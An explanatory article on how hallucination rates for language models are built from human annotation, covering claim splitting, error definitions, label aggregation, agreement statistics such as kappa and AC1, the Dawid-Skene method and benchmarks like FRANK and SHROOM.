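# Human annotation of factual errors and the limits of the gold standard

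## How a hallucination rate is built from human labels

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes write fluent text that is false or has no basis in their source material. Researchers call this hallucination. A hallucination rate is the share of a model's output that contains such errors, and developers publish these rates to compare models. Most rates depend on annotators, people who read the output and mark the errors. Researchers either calculate the rate from the annotators' labels or use those labels to check an automatic labeller. The labels that researchers finally treat as correct are the gold standard, which they use to score models, error detectors and sometimes other people.

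To calculate a hallucination rate, researchers split each answer into units, decide what counts as an error, collect labels, combine them and calculate the percentage. Every step involves a choice, and readers cannot tell from the percentage alone which choices were made.

### Splitting the answer

Consider an invented answer to a question about Marie Curie:

> The physicist Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel, and in 1911 she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry alone. She died in Paris in 1936.

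Curie died in 1934 at a sanatorium in the French Alps, so the last sentence has the wrong place and year. The rest is correct. A claim is the smallest piece of text that a reader can judge true or false on its own. An annotator could reasonably split this passage into ten claims, including her profession, birthplace, birth year and year of death. A span is a stretch of words that an annotator marks as wrong.

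| Unit | Units in the answer | Units with an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Sentence | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Main clause | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Claim | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Word (spans "Paris" and "1936") | 41 | 2 | 5% |

A hallucination rate also depends on how the text is split into claims. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, took biographies of 500 people, written by each of 12 language models, and split the same sentences by several automatic methods. Counting only claims that the sentences actually contained, the methods produced between 20.0 and 42.3 claims per biography on average. The same biographies received different scores on FActScore, which measures the share of claims supported by a source such as Wikipedia. In one of the paper's examples, a model writes that Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher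 and food critic. If the split keeps "French mathematician" together, the correct profession and the wrong nationality become a single false claim. If it omits "food critic", an error goes uncounted, and if it adds that Babbage was an engineer, the model is scored on a claim it never made.

Some text is never labelled. Under the instructions in *TriQua* (2026), a language model first picks out the sentences, or parts of sentences, that an outside fact-checker could in principle verify, then breaks them into facts. This excludes pure opinions, so they don't count in the denominator of the hallucination rate. A project that kept opinions and labelled them "correct" would report a lower rate for the same text.

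Other projects skip the split and have annotators highlight the wrong words. Under the guidelines in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), which concern answers about images, annotators highlight each unsupported stretch separately and prefer content words over function words. Without such a rule, one annotator might mark "Paris" and "1936" while another marks "in Paris in 1936", and they would seem to disagree about an error both had found. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a corpus of Arabic answers, the median span is 6 words long, and 396 answers, or 22.1% of those with a hallucination, contain more than one error. A rate based on whole answers counts each of these the same as an answer with one error.

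The choice between counting claims and counting whole answers matters most when answers differ in length. If each claim is false with probability *p*, independently of the others, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An answer with ten claims, each with a 5% chance of being false, has a 40% chance of containing an error. With twelve claims at 4% each, the chance is 39%. The longer answer is almost as likely to contain an error, even though each of its claims is a fifth less likely to be false.

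OpenAI reported in April 2026 that, on conversations users had flagged for factual errors, individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those by GPT-5.4. Its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per answer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* gives the corresponding figures for that model relative to GPT-5.2 as 33% fewer false claims and 18% fewer answers with an error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the stricter measure, counting answers with any error, again on flagged conversations, and cautions that the resulting rates are far higher than those in ordinary use.

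An older OpenAI chart, for GPT-5, shows that the gap between two models can also depend on the measure used. For o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect and 22.0% of answers had at least one *major* incorrect claim, compared with 4.5% and 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking. This makes o3 about 2.8 times as error-prone by claims and about 4.6 times by answers. At about nine claims per answer, o3's error rate would put at least one error in roughly 70% of its answers if errors were independent. The reported 22% is much lower partly because it leaves out minor errors, and probably also because errors cluster in bad answers. This arithmetic is the same whether people or software label the claims.

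### Deciding what counts as an error

Annotators need a rule for what to mark, and the rules differ. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task on detecting hallucinations, counts a false claim as a hallucination if the model presents it as fact, but only as an error if the model hesitates or says "I don't know". If the Curie answer had ended "I think she died in Paris in 1936, but I am not sure", the last sentence would still be wrong but would no longer raise the hallucination rate.

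More fundamentally, annotators differ in what they compare the text with. A text is faithful if a given source or reference answer supports it, and factually correct if it is true of the world, whatever the source says. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, distinguish two kinds of unfaithful text. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary dates it to 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is neither supported nor contradicted by the source, as when the summary adds that China has begun trials of a Covid vaccine, and it may be true. Some researchers treat the source itself as the standard of fact, so for them faithfulness and factual correctness mean the same thing.

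Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) express the distinction in two formulas in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Let *a* be the model's answer, *R* the set of reference answers and *c* a claim in *a*. The notation $R \models c$ means that the reference gives sufficient evidence for the claim, $R \not\models c$ that it does not, and $R \models \neg c$ that it contradicts the claim. The term $F(c)$ holds when the claim is a specific, checkable detail, such as a name or a date, that annotators judge false under the study's protocol. A value of 1 means "hallucination".

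$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } R \not\models c \text{ for at least one claim } c \text{ in } a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$y_{\text{fact}}(a,R)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } R \models \neg c \text{ or } F(c) \text{ for at least one claim } c \text{ in } a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Under the faithfulness formula, one claim without support in the reference is enough. Under the formula for factual correctness, some claim has to contradict the reference or be a specific, checkable detail that annotators judge false. Take a question about Curie's birthplace, with the one-word reference "Warsaw":

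| Model's answer | Faithfulness label | Factual correctness label |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 0 | 0 |
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| Warsaw, in 1876 | 1 | 1 |
| Warsaw, in 1867 | 1 | 0 |

The two criteria give different labels in the last row. The answer makes two claims, the city and the year. The reference supports the city but does not mention the year, so $R \not\models c$ for the year and the faithfulness label is 1. The factual correctness label is 0, because the year is checkable and true, and the reference does not contradict it. A model that adds correct details therefore scores worse on faithfulness than a model that answers in one word. If the benchmark is supposed to measure truth, such labels are mistakes, and Valjakka and colleagues found many of them when they compared automatic labels with human ones. For a summary of a medical record, however, readers usually want faithfulness, because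 an added detail did not come from the record even if it is true.

A faulty reference leads to mislabeled answers under both criteria. Suppose the reference wrongly gave "Paris". The correct answer, "Warsaw", would contradict it and count as a hallucination under both. The wrong answer, "Paris", would pass as faithful and most likely as factually correct too, because the second formula depends on what annotators judge false, and annotators in this study consulted outside sources only where the reference did not settle a claim.

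### Combining the labels and dividing

Suppose three annotators label the ten claims in the Curie answer. All three mark "1936" as wrong, but only one looks up the place of death and marks "Paris" as wrong too. A majority vote gives each claim the label that most annotators chose, so "Paris" counts as correct and the rate is 10%. If one annotator's mark is enough to count a claim as wrong, the rate is 20%. A soft label records the share of annotators who marked an error, which is 1 for "1936" and one third for "Paris", and the average over the ten claims is 13%. In adjudication, someone later reviews the disputed items. A reviewer who looked up the place of death would mark "Paris" as wrong, and the rate would be 20%. Some studies don't combine labels. Valjakka and colleagues took all 900 of their reference labels from one annotator and used another, who labelled 300 of the items, only to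 check consistency.

The same labels can produce different hallucination rates, depending on what is counted and how the results are averaged. For *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), annotators labelled 400 real dialogues, each with two query-response pairs, and marked hallucinations in 251 of the 800 pairs, or 31.4%. Counted by dialogue, the rate would be between 31.5% and 62.8%, depending on how many dialogues had hallucinations in both pairs. Similarly, if one answer has 2 errors in 10 claims and another has 1 in 2, the pooled rate is 25%, but the mean of the two answers' rates is 35%.

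Refusals to answer change the denominator too. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. If only the questions each model tried to answer are counted, the error rates rise from 75% and 26% to 76% and 54%, and the gap between the models is much smaller.

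### Measuring agreement

Researchers seldom have the true labels, so they measure inter-annotator agreement, the extent to which independent annotators give the same item the same label. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) surveys the measures. The simplest is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two annotators match. It can make annotators look more reliable than they are, because two people who label nearly everything "correct" will match on most items even if they don't read them.

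Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and negative values are below chance. Fleiss's kappa extends this to more than two annotators. It measures observed agreement by the share of annotator pairs that match on each item (one pair in three if three people split two to one) and computes expected agreement from the pooled labels. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − $D_o$/$D_e$, where $D_o$ and $D_e$ are the observed and expected disagreement, and it also works with missing labels and graded scales. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but calculates $P_e$ differently. With two labels, its $P_e$ is 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of "error"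 labels.

The baseline matters a great deal when errors are rare. In each column below, two annotators label 100 claims and agree on 90.

| | Errors common | Errors less common | No shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mark "error" | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Both mark "correct" | 45 | 85 | 90 |
| Only one marks "error" | 5 + 5 | 5 + 5 | 5 + 5 |
| Expected agreement in kappa | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.905 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
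| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

When errors are common, each annotator marks half the claims. Random labels would match half the time (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80. In the right-hand column, each annotator marks only 5 claims, and they never mark the same ones. Random labels in those proportions would match on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905 of the claims, slightly above the annotators' 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905)/0.095, or about −0.05. The AC1 baseline instead falls to 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095)/0.905, or about 0.89.

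Rare errors lower kappa because they push expected agreement towards 1, which leaves little room above chance and makes each disagreement count for more. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute, but kappa was 0.00. Hallucination studies with many errors do not have this problem. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, where 38% to 51% of each model's answers were hallucinated, 90.3% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.808. In *CrossHallu* (2026), a human expert and an LLM judge (a language model that labels another model's output) agreed on 91.1% of items, with kappa and AC1 both at 0.82. If the same people had labelled single claims from a model that is rarely wrong, kappa could have been much lower even if they had worked just as carefully.

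Statisticians disagree about what to do, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes the dispute. Gwet objects that kappa calculates chance agreement as if annotators assigned every label at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to reach when nearly all members of a population are alike, so a low score there does not mean kappa has failed. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compares many coefficients on a million two-by-two tables and favours AC1 over kappa. But *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that "chance" is always a modelling assumption, and cites Vach and Gerke's objection that switching to AC1 replaces the quantity being measured instead of fixing it.

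Kraemer's reply seems stronger for hallucination labels. The annotators' task is to find errors, and in the right-hand column they agreed on none. The AC1 of 0.89 mostly reflects the 90 claims that neither annotator marked. The safest practice is to publish the four counts used to calculate the coefficient.

### Agreement and accuracy

High agreement does not show that the labels are right. Two annotators who know that Curie spent most of her career in Paris might both accept the false claim that she died there. James notes that agreement measures consistency, which can come from oversimplified guidelines, and that tight deadlines may also raise agreement for the wrong reasons. The two annotators in *Halluscoring 2026* reached kappas of 0.94 to 0.98, but they worked from verified answers and supporting evidence. Their agreement is good evidence that they applied the protocol alike, but it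 is not an independent check on the answers, since a mistake in the answer sheet could affect both annotators' labels.

Measuring accuracy requires a comparison with labels that researchers have separate reason to trust. Recall is the share of real errors that an annotator or system marks. Precision is the share of marked errors that are real. The false alarm rate is the share of correct items that the annotator marks as errors. Suppose 100 claims contain 10 errors, and an annotator marks 12 claims, of which 6 are really wrong. Recall is 6/10, or 60%, precision is 6/12, or 50%, and the false alarm rate is 6/90, or about 7%. The measured hallucination rate is 12%, close to the true 10%, although the annotator missed four errors and marked six correct claims as errors. If researchers know the recall and the false alarm rate, they can correct a measured rate.

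The same quantities can describe agreement on spans. James describes the usual method, which treats one annotator's spans as the gold standard, computes the other's precision and recall, and takes their harmonic mean, F1. For the claims in the table above, F1 is 0.90 when errors are common and 0 when the annotators mark none of the same claims. F1 ignores claims that both annotators left unmarked, which avoids the dispute over chance agreement, but it still compares two people who can both be wrong.

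### Three views of the gold standard

Researchers draw different conclusions from this. Some think each claim has one correct label that clear guidelines, training and adjudication will find, so disagreement is mostly a sign of unfinished work. Others think some disagreement is information about the claim, which a majority vote throws away. A third group thinks people should be only one source of the reference labels, along with documents, software and planted errors (known mistakes that researchers insert into a text to see whether readers find them). The choice between these views depends largely on matters of fact: how far annotators agree on errors in summaries and dialogue, whether two labels are enough for partly true and misleading claims, and whether professional fact-checkers reach the same verdicts. It also depends on how many errors people miss in long answers, whether domain experts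 (people with professional qualifications in the subject) label better than crowdworkers recruited online, and what happens when no annotator knows enough to judge a claim.

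## The view that each claim has one correct label and careful procedure will find it

The first view of the gold standard is that nearly all the claims annotators check are like the claim that Marie Curie died in Paris, which is either true or false. If two annotators apply the same criterion to the same claim and give it different labels, one of them has made a mistake. In the invented Curie example, the annotators disagreed about "Paris" only because two of them had not looked it up.

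Supporters of this view blame disagreement on vague guidelines, poor training and carelessness, all of which project leaders can address. If one annotator marks true details as errors because they are missing from the source and another accepts them, the guidelines need a rule. If annotators misunderstand the rule, they need practice and a test. If they stop reading closely after an hour, the project leader can insert known errors and see who misses them. If this view is right, better procedure should raise agreement and bring the labels closer to those of a careful expert.

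### The FRANK benchmark

FRANK, a collection of labelled news summaries from before ChatGPT, was an early and thorough attempt to do all this. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) thought that earlier annotators had disagreed partly because "Is this summary factual?" is hard to answer in one step. They divided errors into seven types so that annotators would look for particular faults. The examples below are invented and refer to this source text: "Marie Curie discovered polonium in 1898 and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. Her husband, Pierre, had died in 1906."

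| Error type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The verb or relation | Curie declined the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. |
| Entity | Who or what the sentence is about | Pierre won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. |
| Circumstance | Time, place or manner | Curie won the prize in 1921. |
| Coreference | What a pronoun refers to | Pierre died in 1906. He won the prize in 1911. |
| Discourse link | Order or cause | Curie won the prize and later discovered polonium. |
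| Out of article | The source does not contain it | Curie was born in Warsaw. |
| Grammatical | The sentence has no clear meaning | Curie the prize polonium won discovering. |

FRANK measures faithfulness to the article, so the true sentence about Warsaw counts as an error.

The annotators were crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had completed a tutorial and scored above 85% on a qualification test. Pagnoni and colleagues paid them 50% more than the US minimum wage, used artificial errors to check their work throughout the task, and offered a bonus for scoring at least 60% on those checks. Annotators saw each sentence within its summary, decided whether it was factual and, if not, chose one or more error types. Three people labelled each of 4,942 sentences, drawn from 2,250 summaries by nine systems. A pilot in which annotators rated whole summaries on a graded scale had produced lower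 agreement.

Fleiss's kappa was 0.58 for whether a sentence was factual, and on average 91% of annotators agreed with the majority. The 91% makes agreement look higher than it was, because with three annotators and two labels, even a sentence that splits them scores 67%. Since a unanimous sentence scores 100%, an average of 91% means that about 27% of sentences split two to one. Even when all three annotators agreed that a sentence was wrong, they often disagreed about the type of error, with a kappa of 0.39.

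The mix of data probably raised the 0.58 as well. Half the articles came from XSum, where each summary is a single sentence and 92% of summaries had an error by majority vote. The other half came from CNN/DM, where the published figures imply that only about 16% of sentences were wrong. Annotators who labelled at random, but at those two rates, would have reached a kappa of about 0.4 on the pooled sentences. Measured against that baseline, agreement on which sentences were wrong within each dataset was only about 0.3. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that the annotators found it easier to recognise a mostly wrong set of summaries than to pick out the wrong sentences in a mostly correct set.

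The comparison with an expert supports the view better. On 201 items, Cohen's kappa between the crowd's majority label and one expert was 0.86. Pagnoni and colleagues compare this with a study by Falke and colleagues (2019), in which crowdworkers judged whether each summary sentence was correct given the article, without a list of error types. Agreement with experts in that study was 0.65 with three crowdworkers per item and never rose above 0.74, even with more than nine. So three annotators using the FRANK procedure agreed with experts more closely than nine or more using the older one, as the view predicts. However, the two studies used different summaries and different experts, and one expert's labels on 201 items are a weak basis for a gold standard.

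### How recent projects reach higher scores

More recent projects report much higher agreement. *Halluscoring 2026* reports a separate kappa for each of 17 language models, ranging from 0.94 to 0.98, across 14,059 Arabic answers in total. Much of the work that made this possible was done before anyone labelled an answer. To build *HalluScore*, the dataset behind those answers, Alansari and Luqman (2026) started with 1,500 questions and removed those that were ambiguous, asked for an opinion, had conflicting answers in reliable sources or lacked a solid reference. They also dropped law as a subject because the right answer varies by country, which would have made labelling less consistent.

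Annotators worked from verified answers, which could also turn a difficult judgment into a simple comparison. One sample question asks in which year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and the model answers 1945. The verified answer gives the University of Damascus instead, so the label is "hallucinated". Without the verified answer, an annotator would have had to notice that the question had a false premise.

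Alansari and Luqman also settled many awkward cases in advance. A false statement introduced by "many people believe" counts as a hallucination, even though another rule excuses hesitant answers. If the main answer is right but an added detail is wrong, annotators label the answer "no hallucination" and record the wrong words separately. The paper still lists subjective judgment as a limitation, especially for partly wrong and culturally nuanced answers.

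The shared task's other dataset, HalluTruthQA, has the opposite rule for added details. One wrong date, quotation or citation makes the whole answer a hallucination, even if its main conclusion is right. Agreement was also high, with a kappa of 0.92, after four domain experts had verified the questions and reference answers and two trained assistants had reviewed them. As in FRANK, it fell as the categories became finer, to 0.86 for broad error types and 0.80 for narrow ones. If the answer to the question about Curie's birthplace is "Warsaw, in 1876", annotators on the first project should label it "no hallucination" and those on the second "hallucination", with almost no disagreement inside either team. The organisers then combined both datasets to train systems for one of the tasks.

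The HalluTruthQA rule can also change a published rate. HalluScore reports the share of right answers with a false detail as 0.03% for Claude Opus. One answer out of 827 is 0.12%, so the figure is probably the fraction 0.03 written as a percentage, and the true share is 3%. If so, the rule would raise that model's factual hallucination rate from 33% to about 36%.

Supporters of the view can reasonably reply that both rules apply to whole answers, and that the conflict disappears once annotators label each claim separately, marking "Warsaw" right and "1876" wrong. This reply works less well for the rule about hesitant answers, because even a single false claim, stated hesitantly, counts as a hallucination under one convention but not under another. Annotators can learn to apply either convention almost perfectly, so their agreement is no reason to prefer one to the other.

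*PerHalluEval* (Hosseini, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) reports similar agreement scores for Persian, using a different method. Three language models wrote false versions of 4,000 correct answers and 4,000 correct summaries, and GPT-4o picked the most believable version of each. Three trained annotators, shown the correct text alongside, then decided whether that version was a hallucination. An item stayed in the benchmark only if at least two annotators called it a hallucination, which left 3,829 answers and 3,917 summaries. Gwet's AC1 was 0.89 for the answers and 0.91 for the summaries.

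Dropping the failures makes sense, since a model prompted to write a false answer will sometimes write a true one, but it leaves the finished benchmark with no items that the majority doubted. The task was also much easier than finding errors in ordinary output. Nearly every item was meant to be false, and an annotator who marked all 4,000 answers as false without reading them would have matched the majority on 96%. When nearly all the labels are the same, AC1 can stay high even though kappa is low. If Hosseini and colleagues calculated AC1 on all 4,000 answers, 0.89 corresponds to a Fleiss's kappa of roughly 0.2 to 0.4, depending on how many of the rejected items failed unanimously. The study shows that people can usually confirm an error when the correct text is next to it. It gives little evidence of how many errors they would find without that text, and annotators of long medical answers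 agree far less.

### From majority vote to estimated error rates

Even well-run projects end with some disagreements, which are usually settled by majority vote. This works well when annotators are about equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. If three such annotators each label 80% of claims correctly, the majority is right on about 90%. It works badly when one annotator checks every date and the other two skim, because the two who skim can outvote the one who checks.

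The obvious remedy is to give better annotators more weight, but identifying them requires the true labels that the weights are supposed to produce. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved a medical version of this problem, in which several doctors take a patient's history and nobody knows the true answers. Their method estimates the labels and the doctors' error rates together.

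With two labels, let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if annotator *j* marks claim *i* as wrong, and 0 otherwise. The unknowns are the prevalence of errors $\pi$, each annotator's recall $r_j$ and false alarm rate $f_j$, and the probability $t_i$ that claim *i* is really wrong.

1. Start with a guess for each $t_i$, such as the share of annotators who marked the claim.

2. Treat these guesses as the truth for the moment, and use them to estimate the prevalence and each annotator's error rates:

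$$\pi=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i t_i \qquad r_j=\frac{\sum_i t_i\,y_{ij}}{\sum_i t_i} \qquad f_j=\frac{\sum_i (1-t_i)\,y_{ij}}{\sum_i (1-t_i)}$$

3. Use those estimates to work out how likely the observed marks are if the claim is wrong ($a_i$) and if it is correct ($b_i$), each multiplied by how common such claims are. Then update $t_i$:

$$a_i=\pi\prod_j r_j^{\,y_{ij}}(1-r_j)^{1-y_{ij}} \qquad b_i=(1-\pi)\prod_j f_j^{\,y_{ij}}(1-f_j)^{1-y_{ij}} \qquad t_i=\frac{a_i}{a_i+b_i}$$

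4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Each product in step 3 has one factor per annotator. An annotator who marks 10% of claims at random has a recall and a false alarm rate of 0.1, so their labels multiply $a_i$ and $b_i$ by the same number and don't affect $t_i$.

Suppose that 10% of claims are wrong and that the method has already estimated the error rates of three annotators. A has a recall of 0.9, B and C have recalls of 0.3, and all three have a false alarm rate of 0.02. Only A marks a certain claim. Then

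$$a = 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.0441$$

$$b = 0.9 \times 0.02 \times 0.98 \times 0.98 = 0.0173$$

and the probability that the claim is wrong is 0.0441/(0.0441 + 0.0173), or about 72%. By majority vote it would count as correct. The same calculation covers the other combinations:

| Who marks the claim | Label by majority vote | Probability that the claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Correct | 0.6% |
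| Only B, or only C | Correct | 11% |
| Only A | Correct | 72% |
| B and C | Wrong | 72% |
| A and one other | Wrong | 98% |
| All three | Wrong | 99.9% |

B and C usually miss errors, so when they leave a claim unmarked, that is weak evidence that the claim is correct. A rarely raises a false alarm, so A's mark is strong evidence that a claim is wrong. The majority vote would find only 47% of the errors, while labelling a claim as wrong whenever its probability of being wrong exceeds 50% would find 91%. A alone finds 90%, so most of the gain comes from identifying A as the most reliable annotator.

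The method can do this without an answer sheet because the annotators' marks overlap unevenly. In this example, A marked 57% of the claims that B marked, but C marked only 20% of them. The percentages are the same if B and C are swapped. We would expect this pattern if A finds most of the errors and B and C each find a few.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, tried the method on another task, choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. They collected up to 25 crowdsourced labels per item for 45 words, at less than half the cost of the conventional approach with trained annotators. For most items the method gave one sense a high probability, even for words on which the trained annotators had agreed poorly. This supports the first view because it shows that poor agreement does not rule out a clear answer, although the probabilities are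 reliable only to the extent that the method's assumptions hold.

### Shared blind spots

Step 3 multiplies the annotators' probabilities together, which is valid only if their mistakes are independent given the true label. Annotators who search the same websites, share the same misconceptions or find the same passages difficult tend to miss the same errors. Passonneau and Carpenter report that in a project on marking names in text, annotators missed the same hard-to-spot names and so agreed more than their accuracy justified.

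Suppose again that 10 claims in every 100 are wrong, but none of the annotators can recognise 4 of the 10 errors. They treat these 4 like correct claims and mark 2% of them by accident. Their marks then look the same as they would if only 6 claims in 100 were wrong, so given enough labels, the method would estimate the prevalence at 6%. If A finds 90% of the recognisable errors, the method would estimate A's recall at 90%, but the true figure is about 55%. Adding annotators who miss the same errors would only make these wrong estimates look more certain.

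With three annotators, the method cannot test whether their mistakes are independent. It has to estimate seven unknowns: the prevalence, three recalls and three false alarm rates. Three annotators can mark a claim in eight combinations, but the shares of these combinations add up to 100%, so the eighth share follows from the other seven. Estimating the unknowns uses all seven shares and leaves none for testing independence.

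Better screening of annotators does not remove the problem. The crowdworkers who passed the screening in *A Needle in a Haystack* (2022) matched or surpassed experts in agreement, but the paper concedes that their correctness may need further calibration. Annotators can also repeat a mistake in the reference answers. One item in *PerHalluEval* asks when Andi Gutmans and Zeev Suraski laid the foundations of PHP 3, a version of the programming language. The reference answer is 1995 and the supposed hallucination is 1997. Eleven of the twelve models accepted 1997 and were marked wrong, which Hosseini and colleagues took as a sign that models are weak on precise dates. But 1997 is when Gutmans and Suraski began the rewrite that became PHP 3. The item stayed in the benchmark, so at least two of the three annotators must have marked the true date as a hallucination, even though they followed the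 procedure correctly.

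## The view that disagreement between annotators should be kept

Annotators can settle a disagreement about a date by looking it up, but some disagreements remain after everyone has read carefully and checked the facts. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which four annotators had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The context is "yeah i can believe that" and the statement is "I agree with what you said." Two annotators thought that the statement follows, and two thought that the context leaves it open. Both readings are reasonable, because people say "I can believe that" either to agree or just to grant that something is plausible. A single label would record only one of these readings.

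This kind of task, called natural language inference, is close to labelling faithfulness because annotators in both decide whether one text supports another. Several researchers have argued that such judgments often lack a single right answer. Aroyo and Welty called their 2015 paper "Truth Is a Lie". Pavlick and Kwiatkowski wrote in 2019 of "inherent disagreements" in people's inferences from text. Plank put the word "problem" in quotation marks in the title of her 2022 paper on human label variation, meaning the differences that remain between reasonable annotators. Leonardelli and colleagues, who include Plank, cite all three papers for the conclusion that datasets should preserve disagreement. On this view, how annotators divide over an item is information about the item, which a majority vote or an adjudicator discards.

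Supporters of this view can also attribute the near-perfect agreement in *Halluscoring 2026* to the absence of ambiguous questions, which left few items that careful annotators could disagree about.

### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreements are different. Suppose annotators check claims against this invented source text: "The Curies discovered polonium in 1898 and named it after Poland, where Marie Curie was born. In 1903 Henri Becquerel received half of the Nobel Prize in Physics and the Curies received the other half. They used some of the money to hire a laboratory assistant."

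| Source of disagreement | Claim | Why the labels differ | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The Curies discovered polonium in 1889. | One annotator misreads 1889 as 1898. | A second look |
| Ambiguous text | Becquerel and the Curies shared the 1903 prize equally. | This is right if it means half for each side, and wrong if it means a third for each person. | Nothing in the text |
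| Background knowledge | The Curies named polonium after a country under foreign rule. | Only one annotator knows that Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary then ruled Poland. | Looking it up |
| Threshold for "supported" | The Nobel Prize helped the Curies' research. | One annotator infers this from the assistant. Another wants the source to say so. | A rule in the guidelines |

The claims about 1889 and foreign rule each have one correct label, so careful procedure should resolve disagreement about them. The claim about equal shares has no single correct label until its writer explains what "equally" means. Guidelines could settle the claim about the Curies' research, but a strict rule and a lenient rule are both defensible, and the project leader's choice will affect the hallucination rate. The case for keeping disagreement therefore depends on how much of it comes from ambiguity and differing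 thresholds.

### Storing and scoring disagreement

To keep disagreement, a project publishes each annotator's labels instead of only the combined one. Anyone can then calculate soft labels, and developers can train an error detector on them. If an item has the soft label *s* and the detector gives it a probability *p* of containing an error, developers can adjust the detector to reduce the cross-entropy:

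$$L(s,p)=-s\ln p-(1-s)\ln(1-p)$$

This quantity is smallest when *p* equals *s*, so the detector learns to predict 0.6 for an item that three of five annotators marked.

Training on soft labels has drawbacks. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of Arabic comments labelled for sexism, models trained this way matched the annotators better on contested comments but worse on unanimous ones. They also treated more comments as contested than the annotators did. A hallucination detector with the same fault would give uncertain verdicts on plain errors.

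Cross-entropy works less well as a score. If annotators split evenly and a system predicts exactly 0.5, the cross-entropy is 0.69. If all of them mark an error and it predicts 0.6, the cross-entropy is 0.51, so the perfect prediction gets the worse score. Leonardelli and colleagues run Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi), a series of competitions in predicting how annotators split, and they dropped cross-entropy in 2025 because earlier work had found several problems like this. For yes-or-no labels they now use the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares for each label. With two labels this is 2|*s* − *p*|, which gives 0 in the first case above and 0.8 in the second.

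Fifteen teams entered the 2025 competition, which used data on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference. On irony in nine languages, the best system had an average distance of 0.422, compared with 0.518 for a baseline that gave every item the same typical distribution. The best system's predicted share was therefore off by about 21 percentage points on average, and the baseline's by 26. Teams could also predict each annotator's own label, and the best error rate on irony was 28.9%, against a baseline of 31.6%.

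Predictions were much better on the inference data, where the same four annotators labelled the items and explained each label in writing. The best error rate was 12.4%, compared with a baseline of 34.5%, and the three leading systems all used the explanations. These results show that annotators differ in partly predictable ways, which carelessness alone would not produce. But none of the four datasets concerns factual errors, and every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data.

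The simplest way to keep disagreement in a hallucination rate is to publish a range. For the Curie answer with the wrong place and year of death, the range would be 10% to 20%. A full range should also allow for the design of the labelling form. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) compares human labels of the same tweets across five versions of a form. Across the versions, the share labelled offensive had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, and the share labelled hate speech had one of 2.7 points. If hallucination labels are as sensitive, a gap of two or three points between models could come from the form.

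### SHROOM and Mu-SHROOM

The SHROOM competitions applied these methods to hallucinations. *SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) describes the first competition, for which five online annotators judged whether each of 4,000 translations, paraphrases and dictionary-style definitions contained only information supported by a reference text. They split three to two on about 30% of items. The answer for one such item depended on the meaning of "cigarette", which some speakers apply to anything rolled and smoked and others only to tobacco.

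The organisers gave each system two scores. Accuracy was the share of items on which the system matched the majority label. Spearman's rank correlation compared the system's ranking of the items, by how likely each was to be a hallucination, with a ranking by the share of annotators who marked each one as a hallucination. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Mickus and colleagues call this second score calibration, but it ignores the size of the probabilities. A system that predicts 10%, 20% and 30% for three items gets a perfect correlation even if 20%, 60% and 100% of annotators marked them as hallucinations.

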